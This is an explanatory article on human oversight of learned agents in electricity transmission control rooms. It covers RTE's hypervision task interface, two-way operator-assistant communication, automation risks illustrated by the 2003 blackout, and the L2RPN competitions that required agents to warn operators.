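# Human oversight of AI in power grid control rooms: hypervision and two-way communication

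## How operators run a transmission grid, and where learned agents come in

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines and substations that carries electricity from power plants to towns and industries. The company that runs it is called a transmission system operator (TSO), such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands and part of Germany. Every TSO has a control room where people called operators watch the network around the clock and change it by remote command. Since about 2019, TSOs and universities have been developing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that propose actions to operators and might one day carry some of them out.

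Human oversight of such a system means that an operator can understand what the AI proposes, judge it, and reject or correct it in time. RTE has suggested hypervision, an interface that shows operators tasks to complete instead of alarms to watch. Other researchers have suggested letting either the operator or the AI start communication, or having each learn from the other. All of these approaches have to fit the rules, remedies and deadlines that operators already work with.

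### The operator's shift

Electricity spreads over every available path from producers to consumers, with more of it on the paths that resist it less, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes what can happen when a line is overloaded. A line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, and if it sags far enough, the current can jump to a tree or to the ground. Protective equipment then disconnects the line, and its power moves at once to the remaining lines. If those become overloaded and also disconnect, the failures can cascade into a blackout.

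*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) is a white paper that introduces grids to machine-learning researchers. It lists three things that operators must keep within limits: the load on each piece of equipment, the voltage, and the balance between production and consumption, which shows up as the frequency of the current. Most of the AI work concerns the load on equipment. The grid is congested when a line or transformer carries more power than its limit allows, or would after a plausible failure.

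Operators spend much of a shift looking ahead. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine at RTE. Studies from the day before identify likely problems and possible actions. During the day, forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. When operators suspect a problem, they test remedies by hand in a simulation tool, choosing what to try mainly from experience. They also plan outages. If a maintenance crew needs a line out of service for a day, the operator has to make sure that the grid can do without it from disconnection until the work ends, including during the evening peak.

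According to Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, software now dispatches power plants, reconnects many lines after a fault and runs the security checks. In most control rooms, operators still switch equipment, study outages and deal with emergencies themselves. Their job is getting harder because wind and solar power make flows less predictable, new connections require more outages, and upgraded equipment sends more alarms. TSOs also run existing lines closer to their limits because new ones are difficult to build.

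The central rule of grid operation is the N-1 rule, which says that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each TSO in the European Union to simulate such losses at least every 15 minutes. Under Article 3, the grid is in the normal state if it is within limits now and would be after any failure on the TSO's list, "taking into account the effect of the available remedial actions". It is in the alert state if it is within limits now but the available actions would not be enough to keep it there after one of those failures. It is in the emergency state once a limit is broken.

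A remedial action is any step that relieves congestion. Kelly and colleagues rank the options by cost. Switching is the cheapest. The operator takes a line in or out of service, or splits a substation in two, to reroute power. Redispatch is next, and means paying some power plants to produce more and others to produce less. Disconnecting customers is the last resort. An operator can use a remedy preventively, before a failure, or correctively, after one. European TSOs may plan on corrective remedies if they would work in time, because the definition of the normal state counts available actions.

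### Three lines and a deadline

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 MW, run side by side from a windy coast to a city. Together they carry 1,200 MW, or 400 MW each, which is 80% of their rating. If one line fails, the other two must carry 600 MW each, or 120% of their rating, so the operator needs a remedy.

One choice is to redispatch 200 MW before any line fails. Plants on the coast produce 200 MW less and plants near the city produce 200 MW more, so the three lines carry 1,000 MW in total, or about 333 MW each. If one line then failed, the other two would carry 500 MW each, exactly their rating. This is safe but expensive. If power near the city costs €50 more per megawatt-hour, the TSO pays €10,000 for every hour of protection, even though no line fails in nearly all of those hours.

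The alternative is to leave the flows alone and prepare a switching action that, if a line fails, would move 200 MW from the two remaining lines onto other routes. This works only if the three lines are not the only connection. It costs almost nothing unless a line fails, but after a failure the remaining lines run at 120% until the switching is done. Lines heat up gradually, so a TSO can permit such overloads for a limited time ("transitory admissible overloads" in the European regulation). In this example, the TSO permits 120% for 20 minutes and the switching takes 5.

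*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) defines the last time to decide as the deadline minus the lead time of the action. For the switching, that is 20 − 5 = 15 minutes after the failure. For a power plant that needs two hours to start, it is 20 − 120 = −100, so the operator would have to decide 100 minutes before the failure, when nobody knows it is coming. The plant therefore cannot serve as a corrective remedy. It can still serve as a preventive one, for which the deadline is the moment when the flow is due to pass 1,000 MW. If the forecast puts that moment at 18:00, the operator must decide by 16:00.

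| Remedy | Deadline | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching after the failure | 20 minutes after the failure | 5 minutes | 15 minutes after the failure |
| Starting a plant after the failure | 20 minutes after the failure | 2 hours | 100 minutes before the failure |
| Starting a plant as a precaution | 18:00 | 2 hours | 16:00 |

Of the two usable remedies, the one at 16:00 gives the operator time to think, but the decision rests on a forecast that may be wrong. An operator who lets 16:00 pass is relying on the switching, and has 15 minutes after a failure to notice it, understand it, check the remedy and give the command. If a TSO doubts that it could act in time, the European regulation requires it to restore compliance with the N-1 rule as soon as possible, without waiting for the failure.

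After the switching, two lines carry 500 MW each. If one fails, the other will carry 1,000 MW, twice its rating, so the operator has to make the grid safe again against the next loss. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American policy allowed 30 minutes for this.

### Why the number of switching actions matters

Operators have long known that switching is cheap, and Kelly and colleagues argue that they use it too little. The obstacle is the number of possible arrangements. A substation with six connections and two busbars, the thick conductors to which everything connects, has 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, because each connection can go to either busbar. Half of those are mirror images of the rest, leaving 32. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰ joint arrangements, about a million billion. A simulator checking a thousand per second would need some 36,000 years to get through them. Many of the arrangements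 make no electrical sense, but discarding those would still leave far too many to check.

Operators can reduce the number of options by changing only one substation at a time. In the example, that leaves 31 alternatives at each of ten substations, 310 in all, which the same simulator could check in under a second. But there are again too many options to check when timing matters. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) describes grid control as a chain of decisions, in which each action affects the later state of the grid and which actions remain available. A plan of three successive changes, with 310 options at each step, has about 30 million variants. The simulator would need more than eight hours to check them all, while the operator with the failed line has 15 minutes.

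A learned agent does most of this computing in advance. It is a program that chooses or proposes grid actions using a policy, a rule that links each state of the grid to an action. It learns the policy from data, simulation or human examples. In reinforcement learning, the program improves its policy by trial and error. It observes the state of a simulated grid (flows, production, connections), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward, which might be high for lightly loaded lines and low for a blackout. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards a little less weight. Because the sum includes later rewards, an action that relieves one line now but causes an overload an hour later scores badly. This trial and error has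 to happen in simulation, since no TSO could let a program experiment on a live grid.

Imitation learning instead trains a program on records of what operators did in past situations, so that it can propose what they would probably do in a new one. Marot and colleagues (2020) complain that conventional optimisation software makes little use of historical data and ignores how operators like to work, so operators are slow to accept it. A program that imitates operators should seem more familiar to them, but it will also tend to repeat their habits, including their neglect of switching. Reinforcement learning is less tied to operators' habits. Kelly and colleagues hope that it will find options operators do not know about, but operators have little experience by which to judge an option that none of them has used.

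*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that, when this work began, finding the best grid configuration at scale was beyond the state of the art, and existing methods needed more computing than control rooms could spare. A year later, in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues (2020) presented an agent that could run a standard test network of only 14 nodes for a simulated week by switching alone. Competitions have since tested such agents on larger simulated grids, but in 2025 Mussi and colleagues still listed large networks among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

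### The ironies of automation

If an agent can propose a good action within the 15 minutes, the operator's task shifts from finding remedies to checking them. Psychologists studied that kind of work long before anyone applied machine learning to grids, and they found several hazards. Operators can lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. People who only watch a machine work can fall "out of the loop" and find it hard to take over again. Skills fade without practice. Operators can also over-rely on the machine, accepting advice they should have questioned or rejected. Marot and colleagues at RTE consider over-reliance and the loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms. They fear that operators would gradually lose their expertise and then need it when the system fails.

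The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her classic 1983 paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Usually, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is difficult because an operator who has spent months watching has lost practice, and a takeover usually comes when something unusual has gone wrong and more skill than normal is needed. People are also slow to recall knowledge they seldom use. Operators need a current picture of the plant as well, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the three-line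 example, if an agent had been managing the flows and handed back control at the moment of the failure, an operator who needed fifteen minutes to form a picture would have used all the time available for deciding on the switching. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because a grid differs from a plant and a grid operator on shift will already know a good deal.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The usual solution is an automatic alarm, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm is not working properly. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, whereas today's grid operators more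 often complain of too many signals. The limit would become more relevant to them if agents took over the routine work.

A TSO installs an automatic system because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct, only whether it looks acceptable. But if the TSO brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of those decisions can be relied on. Bainbridge concludes that where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. This condition is hard for learned agents to meet, since their appeal is that they can search more options than a person can.

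Keeping the operator in charge of every decision does not remove the difficulty either. Bainbridge reports a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

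### 14 August 2003

Twenty years later, operators in Ohio lost their alarms without knowing it. That afternoon a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area of about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified four groups of causes. FirstEnergy, the utility where the trouble began, did not understand the weaknesses of its own network, did not recognise that conditions were deteriorating, and had let trees grow too close to its lines. The regional bodies that should have supported it did not give effective help. The alarm failure belongs to the second group and would not have caused a blackout by itself.

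FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and no further alarms reached the operators. The system had no alarm to tell them that the software had failed. The server running the software failed at 14:41, and a backup server took over the stalled program and failed at 14:54. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and believed that they had fixed the fault. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not check with the control room. Several chart recorders there were drawing flat lines by then, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

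Most of the computer system was still collecting correct measurements, but operators would have had to search many separate displays to find the trouble. They had no reason to start, because a screen without alarms normally meant that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. It phoned again at 15:19, and the operator replied that without any alarms there was no problem to see. Other callers, including a nuclear plant, reported disturbances, but the operators rarely shared these reports with one another. Because the operators had never trained for emergencies on a simulator, the case is poor evidence about whether automation erodes skills, but much better evidence that people can mistake a lack of alarms for safety.

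The regional coordinator had lost its own view of the grid. An analyst there switched off the automatic trigger of a monitoring program to repair a fault, forgot to switch it back on, and went to lunch. Because of this and a later data error, the program was of little use from 12:15 until 16:04.

At 15:05 a major line in the Cleveland area touched a tree and disconnected, though it was carrying only 44% of its rating. The network no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to restore compliance, but its operators did not know the line was out. A second line hit a tree at 15:32. The load on a third line then jumped to about 120% of its normal rating, which was still within its emergency limit. About ten minutes later, that line also hit a tree and disconnected. At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick".

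Smaller lines then began to fail one after another. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected, which set off the wider cascade. The investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing so, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

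## RTE's hypervision proposal: from watching alarms to completing tasks

In Ohio, the measurements that could have warned the operators were spread across many separate displays. Researchers at RTE think that control rooms have too many displays for anyone to follow. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot and colleagues propose replacing them with a single list of tasks and adding an assistant that can converse with the operator. The proposal went through several versions between 2020 and 2022. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, which Marot and colleagues wrote with researchers from TenneT, Delft University of Technology and the Electric Power Research Institute, includes the same idea in a wider plan for control centres.

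### Why watching everything stops working

Whenever control room operators needed something new, the TSO added an application, often with its own format and alarms. Under this approach, called supervision, the operator has to connect the information, decide what matters most and work out what to do. Marot and colleagues think people can manage this with up to about ten applications. Operators now face dozens of screens, and the researchers expect the amount of data to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as TSOs try to forecast a grid that is becoming less predictable.

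More screens would not help, because people can mostly attend to one task at a time and keep only a few pieces of information in mind. *Towards an AI assistant for human grid operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the proposal, gives the limit as four pieces. Today's tools also judge a remedy at a single moment, so an operator who switches a line at noon has to work out how that will affect the evening peak.

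The proposal's first goal is for operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do now, including switching, redispatch and batteries. Its second is for an assistant to keep the rise in operating costs to a few percent, when costs might otherwise double. Nobody has yet tested whether an assistant could achieve either goal.

Marot and colleagues reject the idea that a TSO should remove its operators and let the grid run itself if people cannot keep up. Someone has to coordinate with others, take responsibility for decisions and explain them, and they think only people can reasonably do so today. They compare their assistant with the grades of automation in public transport, which run from manual driving (grade 0) to trains with no staff on board (grade 4). The assistant is closest to grade 2, semi-automatic operation. But the grades measure how much the machine does,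 and give little information about how it works with a person or how several operators work together.

This argument rests mainly on responsibility, so it would still apply if learned agents became better than operators at choosing actions. It is weaker against automating particular tasks, which Marot and colleagues do not oppose. In the joint paper, they want software to take over logging and reporting, which take time without improving situation awareness. They also imagine an "autopilot" that handles fast events within limits set by the operators. Airline pilots once steered continuously and now mostly plan a route for the autopilot to follow. Grid operators might likewise become "navigators" who plan hours ahead and step in only when automation fails.

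That comparison is in some tension with Bainbridge's warning about taking over when a machine fails. Much of the rest of the proposal is about keeping operators thinking about the grid so they can still run it.

### Fast and slow thinking

Marot and colleagues use a theory from psychology to decide what the assistant should do and what to leave to the operator. The theory divides human thought into two systems. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and constantly suggests what to do. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and makes the final decision. In familiar situations System 2 usually accepts the suggestion without much thought, but in unusual ones it can reason about what to do.

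New operators depend heavily on System 2, so they may decide too late or miss news of one problem while concentrating on another. Experienced operators recognise most situations and respond quickly, but they can become overconfident and overlook the detail that makes a case unusual. Relying on System 1 can also lead to several biases, including anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information one sees), confirmation bias (paying more attention to whatever supports one's beliefs) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how things turned out).

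RTE's 2022 proposal likens deep learning to System 1, following the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Deep learning recognises patterns in large amounts of past data and quickly suggests an action, but the proposal describes it as poor at reasoning about causes. The assistant would therefore strengthen the operator's System 1, while the operator's System 2 would still make the decisions. With a simulator, it could also support deliberation by showing what would happen under a different choice. AI systems have become much better at extended reasoning, so this division of labour is less obvious than it was in 2022.

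The comparison also implies that an operator with a good assistant will usually accept its suggestions, just as System 2 usually accepts those of System 1. This is efficient when the assistant is right, but it can also lead to over-reliance.

### What a task contains

Hypervision merges information from the separate applications into tasks and shows the operator the most urgent first, while the applications keep running in the background. Marot and colleagues describe what a task should contain. For example, suppose it is 14:00 and the forecast shows the flow on the three lines from the coast to the city passing 1,000 MW at 18:00 and then rising to 1,200 MW.

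- **Problem:** After 18:00, the loss of one line would overload the other two.
- **Priority:** The task ranks above a routine report and below an overload that already exists.
- **Time left:** The operator has until 16:00 to start the power plant.
- **Context:** The wind is rising faster than the day-ahead study predicted, and a related task concerns maintenance on a nearby line.
- **People involved:** These include the colleague who approved the maintenance and the staff at the power plant.
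- **Suggested actions and their expected effects:** Redispatch would prevent the overload for €10,000 an hour. Switching would cost almost nothing, but would leave a brief overload after a failure.
- **Decision:** The task keeps a record of what the operator chose.

The authors leave a fuller list of task types and fields to later work. They argue that the operator and assistant need a shared representation of a problem to communicate about it, and they propose the task as one.

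In the joint paper, Marot and colleagues base the structure of a task on the "decision ladder", which the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed to describe how operators of complex systems make decisions. On the way up the ladder, the operator notices that something is wrong, gathers information and works out the state of the system. At the top, they predict consequences, compare options and choose a goal. On the way down, they turn the goal into a procedure and carry it out. Beginners take every step, while experts often go straight from recognising a situation to a familiar procedure.

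The context and diagnosis in a task support the way up the ladder, the suggested actions support the choice at the top, and the procedures support the way down. The software records each step, so if a new forecast arrives, the operator can go back one step without starting again. The original ladder describes one task at a time and has no means of ranking several. On a real grid, tasks affect one another, which is one of the stated reasons for bringing them together in a single interface.

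### From forecast to execution

Each task appears on the screen as a digital card. The software usually creates the card when a forecast shows a likely problem, and adds a first diagnosis. As new forecasts come in, it updates the card and may suggest actions. The operator can choose one of them or propose another. If the card includes a procedure, the operator can settle the details in advance and send the action for automatic execution when the time comes.

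Operators can also write their own cards, change one the software wrote, or reorder the list. They can pause a task to deal with another and return to it later, because the software keeps track of their progress. They can pass a card to a colleague, along with its context and any decisions they have made. This would make it easier to share work when one part of the grid is busier than another.

The planned actions describe how the operators expect the day to go. As long as the grid follows this plan, they can keep preparing for later hours, whereas today they would mostly watch screens. If new information no longer fits the plan, the software suggests changes and leaves the decision to the operator.

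### A morning with two forecast incidents

In an example from Marot and colleagues, an operator starts monitoring a grid with two areas at 7:00. Forecasts show that an incident in area 2 at about 8:30 would cause overloads. The only available remedy is preventive, so the operator has just a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. Another incident might cause overloads in area 1 at about 9:00, and the operator can choose from three corrective actions for it.

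The paper does not show how either kind of interface would present this morning's events, so the details that follow are an illustration. The remedy in area 2 is to start a power plant, which takes 88 minutes, so the operator must decide by 7:02 to have it running by 8:30. In area 1, the TSO permits the overload for 20 minutes, until 9:20. The remedies there are switching actions that take 5, 10 and 15 minutes, so the operator must decide on them by 9:15, 9:10 and 9:05 respectively.

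With an alarm display, the operator gets no alarm at 7:00 because nothing is overloaded yet. A forecasting application lists the two future problems by size, with area 1 first because a line there would reach 118% of its limit, compared with 106% in area 2. The plant's start-up time is in a second application and the maintenance schedule is in a third. All the information is available, but an operator who starts with the larger overload will probably miss the 7:02 deadline without knowing it existed.

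With hypervision, the software subtracts the lead times and sorts the tasks by the last time to decide:

| Field | Area 2 | Area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | First | Second |
| Problem | An incident at about 8:30 would load a line to 106% | An incident at about 9:00 would load a line to 118% |
| Last time to decide | 7:02 | Between 9:05 and 9:15, depending on the action |
| Context | The forecast depends on uncertain wind | A new simulation is due at 8:00, and a maintenance outage may be missing from the current one |
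| People involved | Staff at the power plant | The maintenance crew |
| Suggested actions and expected effects | Start the plant: it prevents the overload, but the effect on area 1 is unknown | Three switching actions: each removes the overload in 5 to 15 minutes |
| Decision | None yet | Wait for the 8:00 simulation |

Area 1 is now an easy decision because all three actions will still be available after 8:00, so the operator loses nothing by waiting. In the paper's scenario, the 8:00 simulation shows that the problem has disappeared, which makes waiting the best choice. If the problem had remained, the operator would have had to choose among the three actions by weighing cost, practicality and safety.

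Area 2 is still difficult because the operator has two minutes to decide whether to pay for a plant, based on a forecast that may be wrong and without knowing how the plant would affect area 1. The task list puts the right problem first, but it cannot make the forecast more reliable or replace a simulation that nobody has run. An earlier card would have given the operator more time but would have been based on a less certain forecast. Marot and colleagues do not offer a solution, but they use the scenario to show that even a simple case involves trade-offs, and suggest that researchers build a library of such cases.

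### Who may start an exchange

The second half of the proposal, two-way communication, draws on the work of the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In the 1980s, many AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had written in advance. Suchman argued that people do not follow plans the way expert systems apply rules. A plan helps people focus on what matters, but what they do depends on circumstances the plan did not foresee. In her view, expert systems were ineffective largely because the interaction was poorly designed and the systems did not learn from it. Marot and colleagues conclude that a recommended action should be a starting point, which the operator and the assistant revise as the situation changes.

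Older assistants mostly communicated in one direction at a time. Either the program asked a fixed series of questions, or the user gave it one of a fixed set of commands. RTE's proposal gives Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office that interrupted people with offers of help, as an example of bad design. It cites research in which people and AI worked together more efficiently when both could start an exchange and respond to one, and its own design lets neither side control the whole conversation.

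The assistant should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous or when it lacks information. Marot and colleagues give the example of a program that asks which vehicles are available before finding the shortest route for evacuating wounded people. Similarly, if a grid operator asks for a way to relieve a line, the assistant might ask whether a nearby line will be back from maintenance in time. It should remember the answer so that operators don't have to repeat themselves.

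The proposal adapts general design guidelines for AI products to decide when the assistant should send messages. The assistant should interrupt if a new task is more critical than the current one, but leave the operator alone if the current task is critical. If it is handling a task itself, it should say nothing more until something significant changes. In tense situations, its messages should be fewer, shorter and easier to dismiss. The assistant can also help without conversation. For example, while an operator who likes to check everything by simulation is on the phone, it could rerun the simulations so that the results are up to date when the call ends.

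If a forecast is still too unreliable to justify a preventive action, the assistant should tell the operator and give the likely reason, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. The operator can then wait to decide until just before the action is no longer possible. Operators can also start with a general intention, such as using the flexibility available in one region, and settle the details later. Similarly, they can look at regional wind forecasts first and let the assistant switch to more detailed ones as the hour approaches.

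These rules depend on an accurate estimate of how busy the operator is. Marot and colleagues admit that this is difficult because many of the clues are implicit, but they expect operator feedback to help. An assistant that interrupts too often becomes another source of alarms. But operators are busiest when the grid is in trouble, so staying silent because the operator seems busy may hold back the most important message.

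The assistant should also report what happened after an operator's decision. According to the proposal, control rooms follow up the effects of individual actions poorly, which deprives operators of feedback they could learn from. In the early version of the proposal, the assistant reports in detail how the grid developed after an action. In the 2022 conference version, Marot and colleagues suggest a debriefing, or a comparison of different strategies during the shift.

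Comparing what happened with a simulation of what would have happened without the operator's action is more useful than only recording events. Suppose an operator pays for redispatch on the three lines and no line fails, so the money seems wasted. If the simulation shows that the flow would have reached 1,200 MW without redispatch, the precaution was reasonable. If it shows a peak of 950 MW, the lines would have been safe anyway, and the operator learns something about the forecast's accuracy.

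### OperatorFabric

RTE already had software that could display such tasks. OperatorFabric is an open-source platform that RTE contributed to LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch. Marot and colleagues give it as an example of a hypervision interface. According to OperatorFabric's *Getting Started*, other applications send it cards about events that concern operators. It selects the recipients of each card and displays the card in a feed sorted by severity and relevant time period. Opening a card shows the details. OperatorFabric's *A Smart Assistant For System Operators* compares the feed to a to-do list, with a timeline above it that shows the whole period at a glance.

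A card can also contain a question. The operator's answer goes back to the sender, and others may be able to see it. The sender can set a deadline for responding, which resembles the last time to decide, but its accuracy depends on the person or other program that worked it out. OperatorFabric keeps old cards in an archive, where operators can look up how colleagues reached a decision.

By the time of a talk summarised by LF Energy (2023), RTE had been using the software in production for two years, with around 100 active users for each project. The talk showed how control rooms could use it to coordinate during a crisis. LF Energy's *FOSDEM Energy Devroom* (2025) describes another demonstration, in which RTE's Frédéric Didier sent emergency alerts that recipients had to acknowledge and used question cards to arrange computer maintenance between control centres. Operators could also set tasks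 and reminders to keep track of work across shift changes.

Other uses concern coordination between companies. LF Energy (2020) reported that the first industrial application, *Let's Coordinate*, was for TSOs and the regional centres that coordinate them. The European research project R2D2 later adapted the platform for crises involving both TSOs and the companies that run local distribution grids. LF Energy's *TSO-DSO Coordination Using OperatorFabric* (2026) reports that RTE is developing a version for planning outages over several years. Messages go to a group or an organisation so that work can continue when one person is away.

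The project still depends heavily on RTE. *Annual Review for OperatorFabric* (Bouvier, 2025) reported in September 2025 that RTE made more than half of the contributions. RTE's consulting subsidiary and the Dutch distribution company Alliander also took part. More and more projects within RTE were using the software.

These deployments are good evidence that control rooms find shared cards useful for coordination, but only weak evidence that the assistant is useful, because OperatorFabric mainly distributes and displays information. A TSO has to connect another program to get a diagnosis or a suggested remedy. Work on such programs has continued elsewhere. *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes a platform that combines learned agents with a different interface, InteractiveAI, which its developers planned to integrate at RTE in April 2026.

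Marot and colleagues also want operators to be able to create their own tasks, but LF Energy reports that some production sites have disabled manual cards and accept only cards from other applications. That may suit a system for automatic notifications, but in a hypervision system it would remove one of the main ways operators can correct the software.

### Missing tasks and fading skills

A task list makes it harder to notice problems that are not on it. If no application recognises a problem, nobody receives a card about it, and an operator working through other cards has little reason to look for the problem. An empty task list could then mislead operators, as the alarms' silence did in Ohio.

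Marot and colleagues acknowledge that automatic prioritising can introduce a selection bias, but they expect operators to correct it over time by creating tasks and changing their order. This works well when a task is too low on the list, since the operator can see it and move it up, but it helps much less when a problem never became a task, because the operator has to discover the problem first.

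The proposal is also meant to turn anchoring to the operator's advantage by showing the most relevant information first. But if the software ranks the wrong problem first, anchoring will make the mistake harder to notice. The proposal doesn't include an experiment to test this, but researchers could leave a real problem off the list and measure how long operators take to find it.

The other danger is that a persuasive assistant will make operators less capable. In the joint paper, Marot and colleagues worry that operators will end up merely approving recommendations, and compare this to airport security staff watching a scanner. When the screen shows a single recommendation, people may accept it without thinking.

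The paper's main remedy is to involve the operator earlier. The operator should be able to question a suggestion, add context and refine it over several rounds, and an assistant might also challenge the operator's own plan. Much as Bainbridge did, the paper recommends that operators train regularly and solve some problems by hand. But all of this takes time, and an operator with two minutes to decide about area 2 cannot have a long discussion, so operators will be most tempted to accept the first suggestion when a case is urgent.

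Marot and colleagues also advise starting with routine tasks that take up time but add little value, and moving to the worst cases later. This lets operators learn when to trust the assistant while mistakes do less harm. Whether starting with routine tasks also protects operators' skills depends on the task. They lose little if software writes their reports, but routine outage studies may help them learn their area of the grid.

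The proposal does not settle these questions, because it describes a design and reports no trial of a complete assistant with operators. According to the proposal, no standard test for such assistants existed. The plan was to develop the idea through an industrial research project, Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant (CAB). The proposed measures are how well people perform with an assistant, how much they learn and how usable they find it. The same tests could examine over-reliance and loss of skill, although a short experiment would probably miss skill loss, which happens over months or years.

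In the joint paper, Marot and colleagues recommend building a "shadow control room", a copy of the real one connected to a simulated grid. TSOs sometimes run new software alongside the old in a working control room, but such a trial covers only the conditions that occur while it lasts. In a shadow control room, researchers could create rare emergencies and see how operators and their tools perform. Marot and colleagues add that if a TSO cannot test a process on demand, the process is probably too complex to manage and should not go into service.

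## Agents that must warn the operator: the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

RTE had already built the kind of simulated grid that a shadow control room would need. Since 2019, it and its partners have used such grids to run the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. Teams submit a program, usually a learned agent, and the organisers score it on scenarios the teams have not seen. At first the agents only had to keep the grid running, but in 2021 they also had to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail.

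Such a warning could ease the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. An operator who can rely on being warned does not have to watch the agent all the time, and has a chance to assess the state of the grid before taking over. But warnings have to come early enough for that, and the agent must not send so many that operators stop reading them.

### The simulator and its rules

All the competitions after the first ran on Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how it works. At each five-minute step, the agent receives the full state of the grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how everything is connected. It can then rearrange a substation, switch a line, change what power plants produce, use a battery if the grid has one,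 or do nothing. By default it can change only one substation and one line per step, and it must wait before changing the same equipment again. It can also simulate an action before taking it, which shows the action's effect on the present grid but not which line will fail next.

A line that stays above its limit for too long, typically 15 minutes, disconnects. If any customer or power plant loses its connection, the episode ends in a "game over". An agent that avoids this for a week completes 2,016 steps.

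The simulator handles voltage and balances production and consumption, so the agents do only part of an operator's job. The basic rules also leave out N-1, since they require only that the grid is currently within its limits. To make agents keep some margin, the organisers added an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines without notice. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* links the opponent to the N-1 rule, but the opponent is less strict than that rule. In 2021 it could disconnect only 10 particular lines, one at a time, so an agent could do well on a grid that would not survive the loss of some other line.

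| Edition | Substations | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Switching only |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance |
| Summer 2020 | 36 or 118 | Redispatch and, in one track, the opponent |
| 2021, "with trust" | 36 | Alarms to an operator |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries and more wind and solar power |
| 2023, Paris region | 118 | Alerts about particular lines |

### The "with trust" edition

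Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, expect operators to stay in charge for the foreseeable future, because no agent is reliable enough to run a grid alone. They argue that operators can still trust an imperfect agent if it reports when its own proposals are doubtful. Their competition attracted about 100 participants. The organisers tested the agents on 24 week-long scenarios, in which an opponent disconnected a line about once a day, at random times, for two to eight hours. The opponent was more likely to target heavily loaded lines.

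The organisers divided the grid into three areas, and an alarm had to specify where the trouble was. To stop agents from sending alarms constantly, they gave each agent an "attention budget" to represent the operator's limited attention. The budget held at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget refilled at 1.5 points a day. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours for another.

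Marot and colleagues decided that the ideal warning comes 35 minutes before a blackout, which leaves the operator time to study the problem. They treated anything in the last 10 minutes as too late and anything more than an hour ahead as too vague. If the alarm comes d minutes before the blackout, its score is

100 × F × [1 − ((d − 35) / 25)²],

where F is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. This is the curve in Grid2Op's code. The paper prints a formula with straight lines instead of a curve, but its own results fit the code. For example, an alarm 45 minutes ahead for the wrong area scored 56, as the curve predicts, whereas the printed formula would give 40.

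| What happened | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the week, with any number of alarms | 100 |
| Blackout 35 minutes after an alarm for the right area | 100 |
| Blackout 35 minutes after an alarm for the wrong area | 67 |
| Blackout 15 minutes after an alarm for the right area | 36 |
| Blackout with no alarm in the accepted period | −200 |

A false alarm cost no points, only budget. An agent that sent several valid alarms before a blackout kept the best score among them.

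The alarm score counted for 30% of the total and the operating score for 70%. The operating score ran from −100 to 100, according to slides by Marot (2022). The organisers had explained in an earlier reply on the competition forum (djmax008, 2020, *Score Issue*) that an agent gets 0 if it does no better than leaving the grid alone.

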